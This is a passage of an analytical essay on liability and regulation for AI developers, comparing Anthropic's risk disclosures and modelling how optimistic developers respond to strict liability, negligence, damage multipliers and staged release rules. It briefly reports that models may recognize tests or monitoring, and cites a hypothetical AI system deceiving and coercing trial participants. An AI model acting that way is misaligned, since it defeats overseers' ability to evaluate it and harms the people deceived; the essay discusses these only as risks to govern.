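Anthropic had described many of the same dangers in its August *Risk Report*, which was written for the public.

| Subject | August risk report | S-1 and its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | Risk is "low", up from "very low" | Others inside and outside the company fear catastrophic or existential risks |
| Testing | Models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe | Models may be aware of monitoring, and measuring alignment may become harder |
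| Faster AI research | A considerable speed-up, but less than a doubling | Abilities may advance faster than safeguards |

These statements are compatible. In August, Anthropic rated particular models as they were then, while its S-1 listed what could go wrong over the years that someone might hold its shares. A company can believe both that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that later ones might.

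The admissions about testing in the August report and the S-1 are similar, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not tell investors one thing and the public another. The main difference is that the August report gives a rating, while the S-1 passages describe only what "may" or "could" happen, which is as true of a 25% chance as of a 0.01% chance.

This also prevents the kind of comparison that exposed the German banks, whose two estimates for the same borrower were both probabilities. If Anthropic had to repeat its current risk ratings in its prospectus, with a probability range for each, researchers could compare its estimates in the same way. They could also compare what it tells investors about the speed-up in its research with what it tells other readers.

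### What other companies have disclosed

SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI as well as launching rockets, used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus for risk factors, according to Mint. That is about 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. Mills compares the risk sections of several technology companies at the time they went public. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's 15,600, but Quantinuum's had 50,400. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to humanity, so length alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

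The large technology companies have warned shareholders about AI for years, mostly in milder terms. Microsoft wrote in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that training data might be biased. Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote in early 2019 that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that would hurt its brands. Meta's annual report for 2023 listed misinformation, bias and intellectual property disputes among the risks of its generative AI.

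A company has to tell its investors what matters to them, and the same danger can matter more to one company's investors than to another's. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so an accident big enough to ruin Anthropic might cost their shareholders a much smaller share of their investment. Their disclosures therefore don't show that they think their models are safer than Anthropic's.

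OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a draft before the public sees it. When OpenAI makes its filing public, readers will be able to compare how the two companies describe similar products and incidents.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Part of the increase must reflect the spread of AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Lawyers also have a reason to add a warning once other companies include one, so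 the increase doesn't show that companies became better at judging the risk.

US authorities have mostly taken action over the opposite fault, exaggerating what an AI product can do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million from investors by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand.

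Both distortions can affect a company like Anthropic, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable is also a claim that it is capable. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". The charge fits some warnings better than others. Saying that a model can find weaknesses in software may attract business customers, but saying that the company is losing the ability to measure the model's alignment probably won't.

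### Candor, legal protection or understatement

Mills calls the filing unusually candid and says that no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes. The admissions about measuring alignment and about models doing safety research support her view, because they are specific and unflattering to a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. The passage about existential risk is weaker support, because Anthropic's leaders and staff had publicly warned of catastrophe for years, and a prospectus that omitted the risk would have been easy to challenge in court.

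Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic understated the danger in its filing. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Public statements by the company's staff lend this reading some support. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a more than 10% probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times. If a mining company's chief executive believed there was a 10% chance that its mine would collapse and kill everyone inside, investors would expect the company to report that number, if only as its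 opinion. But these are personal estimates about AI in general, and a company whose staff disagree may have no single figure to report.

Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He adds that the company describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is compatible with the plan Anthropic described to investors if the company expects to reach that confidence without falling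 behind. Otherwise, it would have to give up one or the other, and its managers would have a strong reason to feel confident sooner.

Earlier versions of the S-1 could help separate candor from legal caution. The SEC normally makes a company's confidential drafts public when the company files openly, and later releases its own comments and the company's replies. These documents could show whether Anthropic volunteered the admission about measuring alignment in its first draft in June or added it only after the SEC asked for more detail, which would make it weaker evidence of candor.

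## What does liability do when the developer underestimates the risk?

Anthropic told investors that lawsuits over its agents could hurt its business. Under strict liability, the prospect of such lawsuits should make a developer careful before anything goes wrong, but a developer that underestimates the risk will still take too little care.

### How much care an optimist takes under strict liability

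The managers in the hospital example chose among three amounts of testing. Suppose instead that a developer can spend any amount x on care, in millions of dollars, and that the expected harm is then 100/(1+x). With no care, the expected harm is $100 million. Spending $1 million cuts it to $50 million and spending $4 million cuts it to $20 million, so each extra million prevents less than the one before. Society bears the cost of the care and the cost of the harm:

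total cost = x + 100/(1+x)

More care is worth buying as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. This holds up to x = 9, where the total cost reaches its minimum of $19 million, with $9 million spent on care and $10 million in remaining harm.

Now suppose the developer believes in only a fraction of the true expected harm. Call this fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda). At λ = 1 the developer's belief is accurate, and at λ = 0.5 it thinks the harm is half as large as it is. Under strict liability it minimizes x + λ × 100/(1+x), which gives:

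1 + x = 10√λ

At λ = 0.5, care falls from $9 million to about $6.1 million and the total cost rises to $20.2 million. At λ = 0.16, care falls to $3 million and the expected harm is $25 million, for a total cost of $28 million.

Moderate optimism adds little to the total cost in this model, because the last few million dollars spent on care prevent only slightly more harm than they cost. Severe optimism adds much more. The German banks' default estimates suggest that both are possible. Where the estimates affected required capital, the average estimate was 60% to 86% of the actual default rate, depending on the year. The same error by a developer would raise the total cost by at most $0.7 million. For the banks' safest quarter of loans, the estimate was about 11% of the actual rate, and an error of that size would raise the total cost to about $32 million.

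### Why negligence can work better

Suppose a court requires $9 million of care and makes a developer that spends less pay for all the harm. A developer that complies spends $9 million and owes nothing. If it doesn't comply, its best choice is the same as under strict liability, and it expects care and damages together to cost 20√λ − 1. It therefore complies if:

9 ≤ 20√λ − 1, or equivalently λ ≥ 0.25

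| λ | Care, strict liability | Total cost, strict liability | Care, negligence | Total cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 20.2 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 24 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.16 | 3 | 28 | 3 | 28 |

Negligence corrects all but the most optimistic developers because a developer that falls even slightly short of the required care becomes liable for damages. At λ = 0.5, a developer underestimates its expected damages by half. It still complies, because spending $8.9 million would save it $0.1 million on care but leave it expecting to pay about $5 million in damages. Below λ = 0.25, a developer expects to pay less in damages than it would spend on the extra care, so it takes no more care than under strict liability.

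The jump depends on how courts treat causation. A victim usually has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If the agent would have broken into the hospital's network even after $9 million of testing, the developer may owe nothing for skipping some of it. Marcel Kahan showed in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989) that the jump disappears if negligent injurers pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In the developer model, the developer would then pay only for harm above $10 million. At λ = 0.5, a developer spending $6.1 million on care would expect to pay about $2.1 million in damages. The total of about $8.1 million is less than the cost of complying, so the developer would take the same inadequate care as under strict liability.

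A negligence rule is therefore least affected by a developer's underestimate of the risk when courts can't tell which accidents the missing care would have prevented and hold the developer liable for all of them. Courts may often be unable to tell with AI, since nobody can easily rerun an accident with a better-tested model. But they could hold the developer liable for none of the accidents instead.

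### What the court has to know

Negligence also requires the court to know that $9 million is the right amount of care, which depends on the same facts about the model that gave the developer its information advantage. But the court has some room for error. At λ = 0.5, negligence does better than strict liability for any required level between $6.1 million and $13.1 million, the levels a court would choose if it estimated the harm at half or twice its true value. At λ = 0.8, the range narrows to between $7.9 million and $10.2 million. As long as the developer complies, negligence does better when the court misjudges the risk by a smaller factor than the developer does.

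*Optimism and auditor liability* (Bigus, 2016) finds similar effects in a model of auditors, who may have to compensate investors if they miss serious errors in a company's accounts. Optimistic auditors overrate their chances of finding such errors and take too little care under strict liability. A negligence rule distorts their effort less if the required care is close to the efficient level. But if the required care is too high, auditors ignore the requirement and take the same inadequate care as under strict liability. In the developer model, a developer with accurate beliefs would obey any requirement up to $19 million, but one with λ = 0.5 would obey only up to about $13.1 million.

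Legal requirements are often vague when a technology is new. Suppose a developer thinks a court is equally likely to require $7 million, $9 million or $11 million of care. If it judged the risk accurately, it would spend $11 million to be sure of meeting the standard, which is too much. With λ = 0.5, it would spend $9 million, because it expects to lose less from being found negligent. Its optimism happens to cancel the effect of the vague standard here, but with λ = 0.25 it would spend only $4 million. Bigus finds that negligence becomes more favorable relative to strict liability as optimism increases, even under vague standards if they are strict enough or the auditor is optimistic enough.

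Courts set these standards after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) model auditors who take too much care because they expect judges to show this hindsight bias. They find that a sufficiently strict standard can restore efficient care. Similarly, in the developer model, if a court demanded more than $19 million of care, a developer with accurate beliefs would choose not to comply, accept that it would have to pay for any harm, and spend $9 million on care. An optimist wouldn't comply either, but it would spend less, so this remedy works only on injurers who judge the risk correctly.

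A court also needs evidence of how much care the developer took. In most jurisdictions the victim must provide it, but some European legal systems have adopted rules that presume the injurer was negligent (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022, *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*). Such a presumption could make a developer disclose its test records, which would show the court what precautions it took. The court would still have to decide how much care the law required.

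### Raising the damages

Courts could instead keep strict liability and correct the developer's mistake by multiplying damages by 1/λ. A developer that expects only half the true harm (λ = 0.5) would face double damages. It would expect to pay half of that, which equals the true harm, so it would spend $9 million on care. At λ = 0.16, courts would have to award 6.25 times the harm.

A court needs to know both the true risk and what the developer believed the risk was to choose the multiplier. The developer's written estimate may not reveal that belief. If courts set the multiplier by comparing the written estimate with the true risk, a developer could reduce its damages by writing down a higher risk than it believed.

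A court could also try to infer λ from how much the developer spent. In the model, spending of $6.1 million implies that λ is 0.5. But the court can do this only if it knows how much harm each level of care prevents, and in that case it could simply require the developer to spend $9 million. The inference could also be wrong, because a developer that judged the risk accurately but could pay only half of any damages would spend the same $6.1 million. Raising the damages wouldn't change that developer's behavior, because it couldn't pay the increase.

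Applying the wrong multiplier can cost as much as leaving the bias uncorrected. If a court quadruples damages for a developer whose belief was accurate, the developer will spend $19 million on care and the total cost will be $24 million, the same as for an uncorrected developer with λ = 0.25.

Higher damages are safer when combined with a negligence rule, because developers that comply don't pay them. Doubling damages for negligent developers would extend compliance from λ = 0.25 down to λ = 0.125. A multiplier larger than necessary wouldn't lead anyone to take too much care, as long as the required level of care was right. If that level was too high, however, the larger penalty would make developers comply with it more often. Chakravarty and Kelsey, in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, propose such a combination for environmental accidents with unknown probabilities. Bigus finds that punitive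 damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) counteract optimism under both rules, especially strict liability.

American law limits courts' ability to correct a developer's optimism with punitive damages. Courts usually reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a sincerely optimistic developer may be neither malicious nor reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. Correcting a developer with λ = 0.05 would require punitive damages of 19 times the compensation.

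### Care and the scale of release

A developer also decides how widely to release its agent. Suppose it has to spend on care separately for each kind of customer, such as hospitals or banks. Suppose also that serving hospitals would bring $12 million in benefits, all of which go to the developer, and that the total cost would be $19 million even with the best level of care. Society would then be better off if the developer didn't serve hospitals.

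Under strict liability, a developer with λ = 0.5 expects care and damages to cost $13.1 million, so it stays out of the market. Under negligence, it spends $9 million on care, owes nothing more, and enters the market, at a net loss to society of $7 million. Strict liability can therefore limit harmful releases even when the developer is fairly optimistic. This advantage disappears at λ = 0.25, because the developer expects to pay $9 million under either rule and takes less care under strict liability.

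*Probability Errors* (2003), by the legal scholar Eric Posner, examines how misjudging the probability of an accident affects accident law. Parisi and Luppi, in *Más allá de la Responsabilidad*, cite him for the point that overly optimistic people take too little care and cause more accidents. Such people may think an accident won't happen, or that a little care will reduce its probability to zero.

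The second belief could fit an AI executive who warns about the technology but trusts her own safeguards. Suppose she correctly puts the expected harm at $100 million without safeguards, but thinks each dollar of care works four times as well as it does. She chooses her spending x, in millions of dollars, to minimize x + 100/(1+4x), so she spends $4.75 million, about half the right amount. The total cost is then about $22.1 million. To correct her mistake, she would need evidence about how well her safeguards work, since she already knows how dangerous an unprotected model is.

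### Welfare by the true risk or by the parties' beliefs

The developer model calculates total cost from the true risk. So does *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007), by the legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum, which covers accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer in his model faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities, and so gives an estimate of the risk only part of the weight and divides the rest between the best case and the worst case. An optimist gives more of the remainder to the best case. A developer that gave an accurate estimate 80% of the weight and put the other 20% on there being no accident would act like a developer with λ = 0.8.

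Teitelbaum found that neither strict liability nor negligence is efficient in general under ambiguity, but that negligence is more robust. Chakravarty and Kelsey also conclude that negligence is likely to do better when both sides can affect the accident. Mondello (2013), in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, disagrees and thinks no general ranking is possible. In his model, injurers form beliefs about the cost of a major accident and never reach the best level of care under either rule. Both rules produce the same care if the court and the regulator agree, but otherwise the better rule depends on how optimistic the injurer is.

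Franzoni reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Teitelbaum. When injurers are more optimistic than victims, he favors strict liability with damages larger than the harm. In his model, the injurer and the victim have seen the same inconclusive evidence and reasonably disagree about what it means. He looks for the rule they would choose together, judging each party's costs by that party's own beliefs, without asking which of them is right.

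On that measure, moving the loss to an optimistic injurer makes both sides better off. The victim gets rid of a risk they think is large, and the injurer accepts it because they think it is small. Damages above the harm extend this trade. Franzoni compares them to a lottery ticket that the victim values at more than it costs the injurer.

The table applies both measures to a developer with λ = 0.8, assuming the public estimates the risk accurately. For strict liability, it includes damages of 1.25 times the harm, which would correct the developer's care, and about 1.67 times the harm, which Franzoni's formula gives in this example.

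| Rule | Care | Total cost by the true risk | Total cost by each side's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, damages equal to the harm | 7.9 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Strict liability, damages 1.25 times the harm | 9 | 19 | 16.5 |
| Strict liability, damages 1.67 times the harm | 10.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| Negligence, required care of 9 | 9 | 19 | 19 |

Negligence ties for the best rule when judged by the true risk, but it is clearly the worst when judged by the parties' own beliefs, because it leaves the loss with the public, which fears it more than the developer does. Most of the apparent gain from strict liability comes from this disagreement. The developer expects to pay less than the public expects to receive, and at least one of them must be wrong.

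Two people who each expect to win a lawsuit may both prefer a trial to a settlement, even though their beliefs can't both be true. Franzoni therefore also applies a stricter test, which a change passes only if there is a single belief that would make it good for both sides if they both held it. A move between negligence and ordinary strict liability passes. Damages far above the harm may fail, because they can lead the injurer to spend more on care than any belief about the danger could justify.

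Whether Franzoni's approach suits AI depends on why the developer is optimistic. If experts who have seen the same evidence disagree about a catastrophe that has never happened, a court has no obvious way to tell whose estimate is right. But if a developer ignores its own test results because a rival is about to release a model, its belief isn't reasonable in Franzoni's sense and his argument doesn't apply. Franzoni also assumes that lawmakers know what each side believes and that neither side can manipulate this. A developer that faced higher damages for being optimistic would have a reason to claim it was worried.

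The two approaches also differ less in court than in theory. A judge who wants to use the true risk still has to rely on someone's estimate of it, and neither approach would use the developer's. Under negligence, Franzoni would base the required care on the victims' beliefs, since they bear the remaining risk. A judge following Teitelbaum would probably use the best independent estimate available.

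### Forgiving the optimist

In *Beyond Liability*, Parisi and Luppi (2009) suggest exempting people from liability for accidents caused by their optimism. Giving people accurate statistics often doesn't correct that optimism, because they tend to think they are better than average.

In one example, a driver thinks he can speed through a crossing safely, and a pedestrian thinks she can get across in time. Each notices overconfidence in other people more readily than in themselves. If the law exempts the driver from liability, the pedestrian bears the loss. She expects drivers to be overconfident, so she has good reason to be more careful.

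Parisi and Luppi first supported this idea with numerical examples and said that a general proof would need a formal model. Luppi and Parisi (2016) built one in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* and concluded that forgiveness may often be the most effective way to correct optimism. *Forgiving Overconfidence in Tort Law* makes the same argument. An earlier version of the 2016 paper limited the result to "some circumstances". Luppi and Parisi also found that optimism makes splitting the damages according to fault work better than denying a careless victim any compensation.

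Exempting a party from liability works only if somebody else can prevent the accident. The hospital could keep backups, but it can't test the agent and may not know that the agent exists. In the developer model nobody else can prevent the accident, so a developer exempt from liability would spend nothing on prevention and the expected harm would be $100 million. Strict liability leads to a far better outcome, even when the developer's λ is 0.16.

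The argument is stronger for businesses that set up and supervise an agent themselves, since they can limit what it can access. But they may be optimistic too. Parisi and Luppi describe a case where a manufacturer could have insulated a crane cheaply but instead warned users to keep it ten feet from high-voltage lines. An operator didn't follow the warning, and the court refused to find the crane unreasonably dangerous. Courts later abandoned this approach. Parisi and Luppi think it is easier for a manufacturer to design a safer product than to get users to understand every risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer shouldn't escape liability just by telling customers to watch the agent closely.

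### Evidence from experiments

Laboratory experiments provide only limited evidence about these predictions. Pannequin and Ropaul (2015) tested how people respond to each rule when they aren't sure of the risk. Participants played an injurer who could pay to make a possible accident less harmful and could also buy insurance against claims. Sometimes they knew the chance of an accident exactly, and sometimes only imprecisely. Under negligence, participants chose the socially best level of protection whether they liked or disliked uncertain odds. Under strict liability, they didn't choose efficiently when the odds were uncertain.

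This result fits the prediction that negligence is more robust. But people can like uncertain odds without underestimating a danger. The experiment also set the standard of care correctly, so it tested how people respond to a well-informed court but left open whether a real court would know enough to set that standard.

In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) let participants take actions that benefited themselves but might impose losses on others. Both liability rules made people more considerate, and strict liability seemed to have the larger effect. The experiment included weak enforcement, under which the expected penalty was too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. If people take the rule itself to mean that they should not harm others, it may influence an optimist in a way that the developer model leaves out.

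Researchers could test optimism more directly by adapting the experiment in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013). Participants decided how much a firm should invest in preventing environmental disasters, and the authorities couldn't observe their choice. If researchers also gave participants ambiguous evidence about the risk and paid them for accurate private estimates, they could calculate each participant's λ. They could then check whether participants with λ above 0.25 take the required care under negligence but too little under strict liability.

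### When the injurer is a company

A company's engineers may have a λ close to 1 while the executives who set the budget have a much lower one, as seems to have happened at NASA. Under strict liability, the executives' λ determines how much care the company takes. Under negligence, a company lawyer can insist on the required care without settling who is right about the danger. This works only if the requirement is clear, and courts have had little chance to say how much testing an AI agent needs.

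Competition can make optimism profitable until an accident happens. Suppose two developers sell the same service under strict liability, and each charges just enough to cover the costs it expects. The accurate developer charges $19 million and the one with λ = 0.5 charges $13.1 million, so customers choose the optimist until an accident bankrupts it. Under negligence, both would spend $9 million on the required care and charge the same price. Only developers with λ below 0.25 could still undercut their rivals, by skipping that care.

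A company can also promise its customers damages by contract. Franzoni expects optimistic firms in a competitive market to offer worried customers more than their losses if a product harms them, because the firms think the promise will cost them little and the customers value it highly. He thinks customers might reasonably be skeptical of new AI products, in which case strict liability with higher damages would suit both sides. For example, an AI company could show that it believes its agent is safe by promising to pay customers twice the value of any data the agent destroys. It would need to exclude losses caused by the customer's own carelessness.

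Franzoni contrasts this with the usual behavioral argument for strict product liability. That argument assumes that consumers misjudge the danger and managers judge it correctly, so making the company pay protects consumers from their own mistakes. If managers underestimate the danger, strict liability will still compensate customers when the company can pay, but the company will take too little care and charge too little, so customers will buy too much of a dangerous product.

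## When is regulation better, if the regulator knows less but the developer is biased?

Under strict liability, a developer chooses its precautions based on its own estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is too low. A regulator can make this decision instead, but it usually knows less about each model and has to write one rule for models that differ. In Shavell's example, a uniform rule did worse than liability as long as the parties could pay damages and were likely to be sued. But the example assumes that the parties know their own risks, and the comparison changes if they underestimate them.

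### One rule for two kinds of developer

Suppose half of all developers have a fairly safe agent and half have a dangerous one. As before, x is the amount a developer spends on care, in millions of dollars. The expected harm is 36/(1+x) for the safer agent and 196/(1+x) for the dangerous one. Each developer knows which kind it has. The regulator knows both formulas but can't tell the agents apart.

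The right amount of care is $5 million for the safer agent and $13 million for the dangerous one. Developers with accurate beliefs choose these amounts under strict liability. Care and harm together then cost $11 million for the safer agent and $27 million for the dangerous one, an average of $19 million.

The regulator does best by treating every agent as average and requiring about $9.8 million of care. Developers of safer agents then spend too much and developers of dangerous ones too little, so the average total cost rises to $20.5 million.

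Now suppose developers believe in only a fraction λ of the true expected harm. Under strict liability, the average total cost becomes:

10(√λ + 1/√λ) − 1

This is less than $20.5 million only if λ is above about 0.46. If developers underestimate the harm by half, liability still does slightly better than regulation, at $20.2 million. If λ is below about 0.46, regulation does better, because the developers' bias costs more than the regulator's ignorance.

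Liability would be better than regulation if developers' estimates were as far off as the German banks' average estimate. But if they were as far off as the banks' estimates for their safest loans, regulation would be better, and liability would cost $32.5 million.

The threshold also depends on how much expected harm differs between developers. If the expected harms were 16/(1+x) and 256/(1+x), accurate developers would still cost society $19 million on average, but the best uniform rule would cost $22.3 million. Liability would then be better as long as λ was above about 0.32. If all agents were equally dangerous, one rule would suit them all, and any optimism among developers would make regulation better.

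A legislature can also combine regulation and liability, as Shavell recommended. At λ = 0.5, adding a required minimum of $5 million to strict liability lowers the average cost to $19.8 million, less than with either alone. The minimum is exactly the right amount for the safer agent, and fear of lawsuits still leads developers of the dangerous one to spend $8.9 million.

### Optimism combined with an inability to pay

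Under strict liability, a developer whose assets cover only a share q of the harm takes as much care as an optimist with λ = q. If that developer is also an optimist, it takes into account only λ × q of the expected harm.

| Developers | Share of the harm they act on | Average cost under strict liability | Average cost under the uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and able to pay | 1 | 19 | 20.5 |
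| Slightly optimistic (λ = 0.8) | 0.8 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Able to pay half (q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Both | 0.4 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

In this example, neither problem alone is large enough to make regulation better than liability, but the two together are. A legislature that considered each problem separately could therefore wrongly conclude that liability was enough.

Negligence may not solve the combined problem either. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, generally prefers negligence to strict liability for AI, partly because it gives developers better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% if the developer does nothing, 1% with a basic $10 million safety program, 0.5% with an advanced $50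 million program, and 0.1% with a comprehensive $200 million program.

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society. But under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it buys the basic program and expects to pay $60 million in total. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs. If a court clearly required the advanced program, the developer would buy it, because complying would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to pay with the basic program. But if the court required the comprehensive program, a developer that cared only about money would refuse, because complying would cost $200 million.

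If this developer believed the risks were half their true size, it would expect the basic program and its liability to cost only $35 million. It would then not buy even the advanced program. A regulator could still require the comprehensive one if it could check compliance and block the release. The threat of a blocked release doesn't depend on how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is.

### Regulators make mistakes too

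The uniform rule costs $20.5 million only if the regulator knows the average harm. If the regulator's estimate is half or twice the true value, the rule costs $21.8 million, and liability is better for any λ above about 0.35. If the regulator and the developers underestimate the harm by the same factor, liability is always better, because developers still know which kind of agent they have.

A captured regulator, which serves the industry instead of the public, may adopt the developers' low estimates. Delay in updating a rule can have the same effect. If the expected harm has doubled since the regulator wrote the rule, the rule now requires as little care as if the regulator had underestimated the harm by half.

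Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts have some advantages over regulators. They can consider each case separately, and a company would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. But a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if forced to pick, partly because liability could result in the most activity by the companies that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". In the example with two kinds of agent, every developer has the same λ. If λ varied, this effect would mean that a typical release came from a developer with a lower λ than the typical developer's. Regulation can require the same precautions from every developer.

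### Why a tax does not correct hidden optimism

A government could instead tax developers for the risk they create and let them decide how to respond. The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this can fail when developers are optimistic and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. In the first period of the paper's model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited group of users. In the second, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

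In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent is worth $10 to each of 100 million possible users, and the developer can charge that much in each period. The agent causes other people either $5 or $25 of harm per user. The regulator considers the two figures equally likely and so expects $15. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance of the lower figure and so expects $7.

A tax charged after the harm occurs works like strict liability. The developer expects to pay $7 per user and releases the agent to everyone, though the regulator expects society to lose $5 per user.

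Suppose the regulator instead taxes the developer in advance at its own estimate of the harm, $15 per user. The developer would then lose $5 on each user in the first period. But if a limited release showed that the harm was only $5, the tax would fall to $5, and the developer could earn $500 million in the second period. Suppose the chance that the release reveals the true harm is 10% with 1 million users and increases with the square root of their number. Given the regulator's beliefs, the best test has 6.25 million users. The optimistic developer thinks low harm is more likely than the regulator does, so it values the test more and runs it on about 20 million.

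A first-period tax of $19 per user would reduce the optimist's test to the right size. But under the same tax, a developer that shared the regulator's beliefs would test on only 1.9 million users. To set the right tax, the regulator would need to know what each developer believed, and an optimist would have a reason to claim it was worried so that it paid $15 instead of $19.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids this problem. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or only to a limited number of users. After a limited release, it uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider one or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, the regulator would drop the tax and cap the test at 6.25 million users. Because each user brings in $10, every developer would want at least that many, so the regulator wouldn't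 need to know developers' beliefs.

The second stage is useful only if a release can be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so in that case the rule is to forbid the release if the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

The two-stage rule is best when welfare is measured by the regulator's beliefs, as it is in the model. If the developer's estimate of $7 were right, a full release would bring society $300 million in the first period, and the cap would forgo more than 90% of that. The regulator must also be able to trust the test results. A developer that ran the test itself would have the same reason as the German banks to report a low risk.

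Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can collect damages. Their case for regulation therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from developers' optimism rather than their better information.

### Weil's case for liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the comments on California's draft report, draws the opposite conclusion from disagreement about AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that a regulator can't write a sensible rule until people roughly agree how large the danger is, and that politics tends to amplify their disagreements. Courts, by contrast, can wait until someone has been harmed. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he repeats the comments' point that liability puts developers' inside knowledge to use.

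He prefers strict liability because he expects courts to ask narrow questions under negligence. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip required such a heavy car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects juries to treat the release of a dangerous model in much the same way.

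Ordinary damages can't fully deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a catastrophe could have happened. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That is an expected harm of $2 billion, so Weil would award each of the 100 participants another $20 million in punitive damages.

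These punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far above what the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision suggested would usually be constitutional. Weil accepts that courts resist such multiples. He concedes that estimating the risk of a catastrophe is hard, but replies that regulators have to estimate it too, at least implicitly. A jury would make its estimate later, with evidence from an actual failure.

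However, the developer still has to predict these awards before it releases the system. The prospect of paying $2 billion matches the expected harm only if an accident like the drug trial is certain to happen. If the developer thinks the chance is 10%, it expects to pay $200 million. In an online comment, Weil agrees that his proposal wouldn't work very well if decision-makers expected such warnings to be rare.

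When fewer smaller accidents serve as warnings, punitive damages also can't deter as large a catastrophe. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss. If the biggest insurable loss were $10 billion, the limits would be $10 trillion and $100 billion.

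Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

### Would liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan's main objection to relying on liability is that it can reduce what developers know by discouraging them from testing their models. A victim's lawyer can use a company's test results to prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

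Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent has a flaw, which would cause $10 million of harm on average. The developer could find the flaw with a $500,000 test and fix it for $2 million. Testing and any needed fix would cost the developer $1.1 million on average and prevent an average of $3 million of harm. But suppose victims could prove what caused their losses only 20% of the time. The developer would then expect to pay only $600,000 in damages if it didn't test, so it would choose not to.

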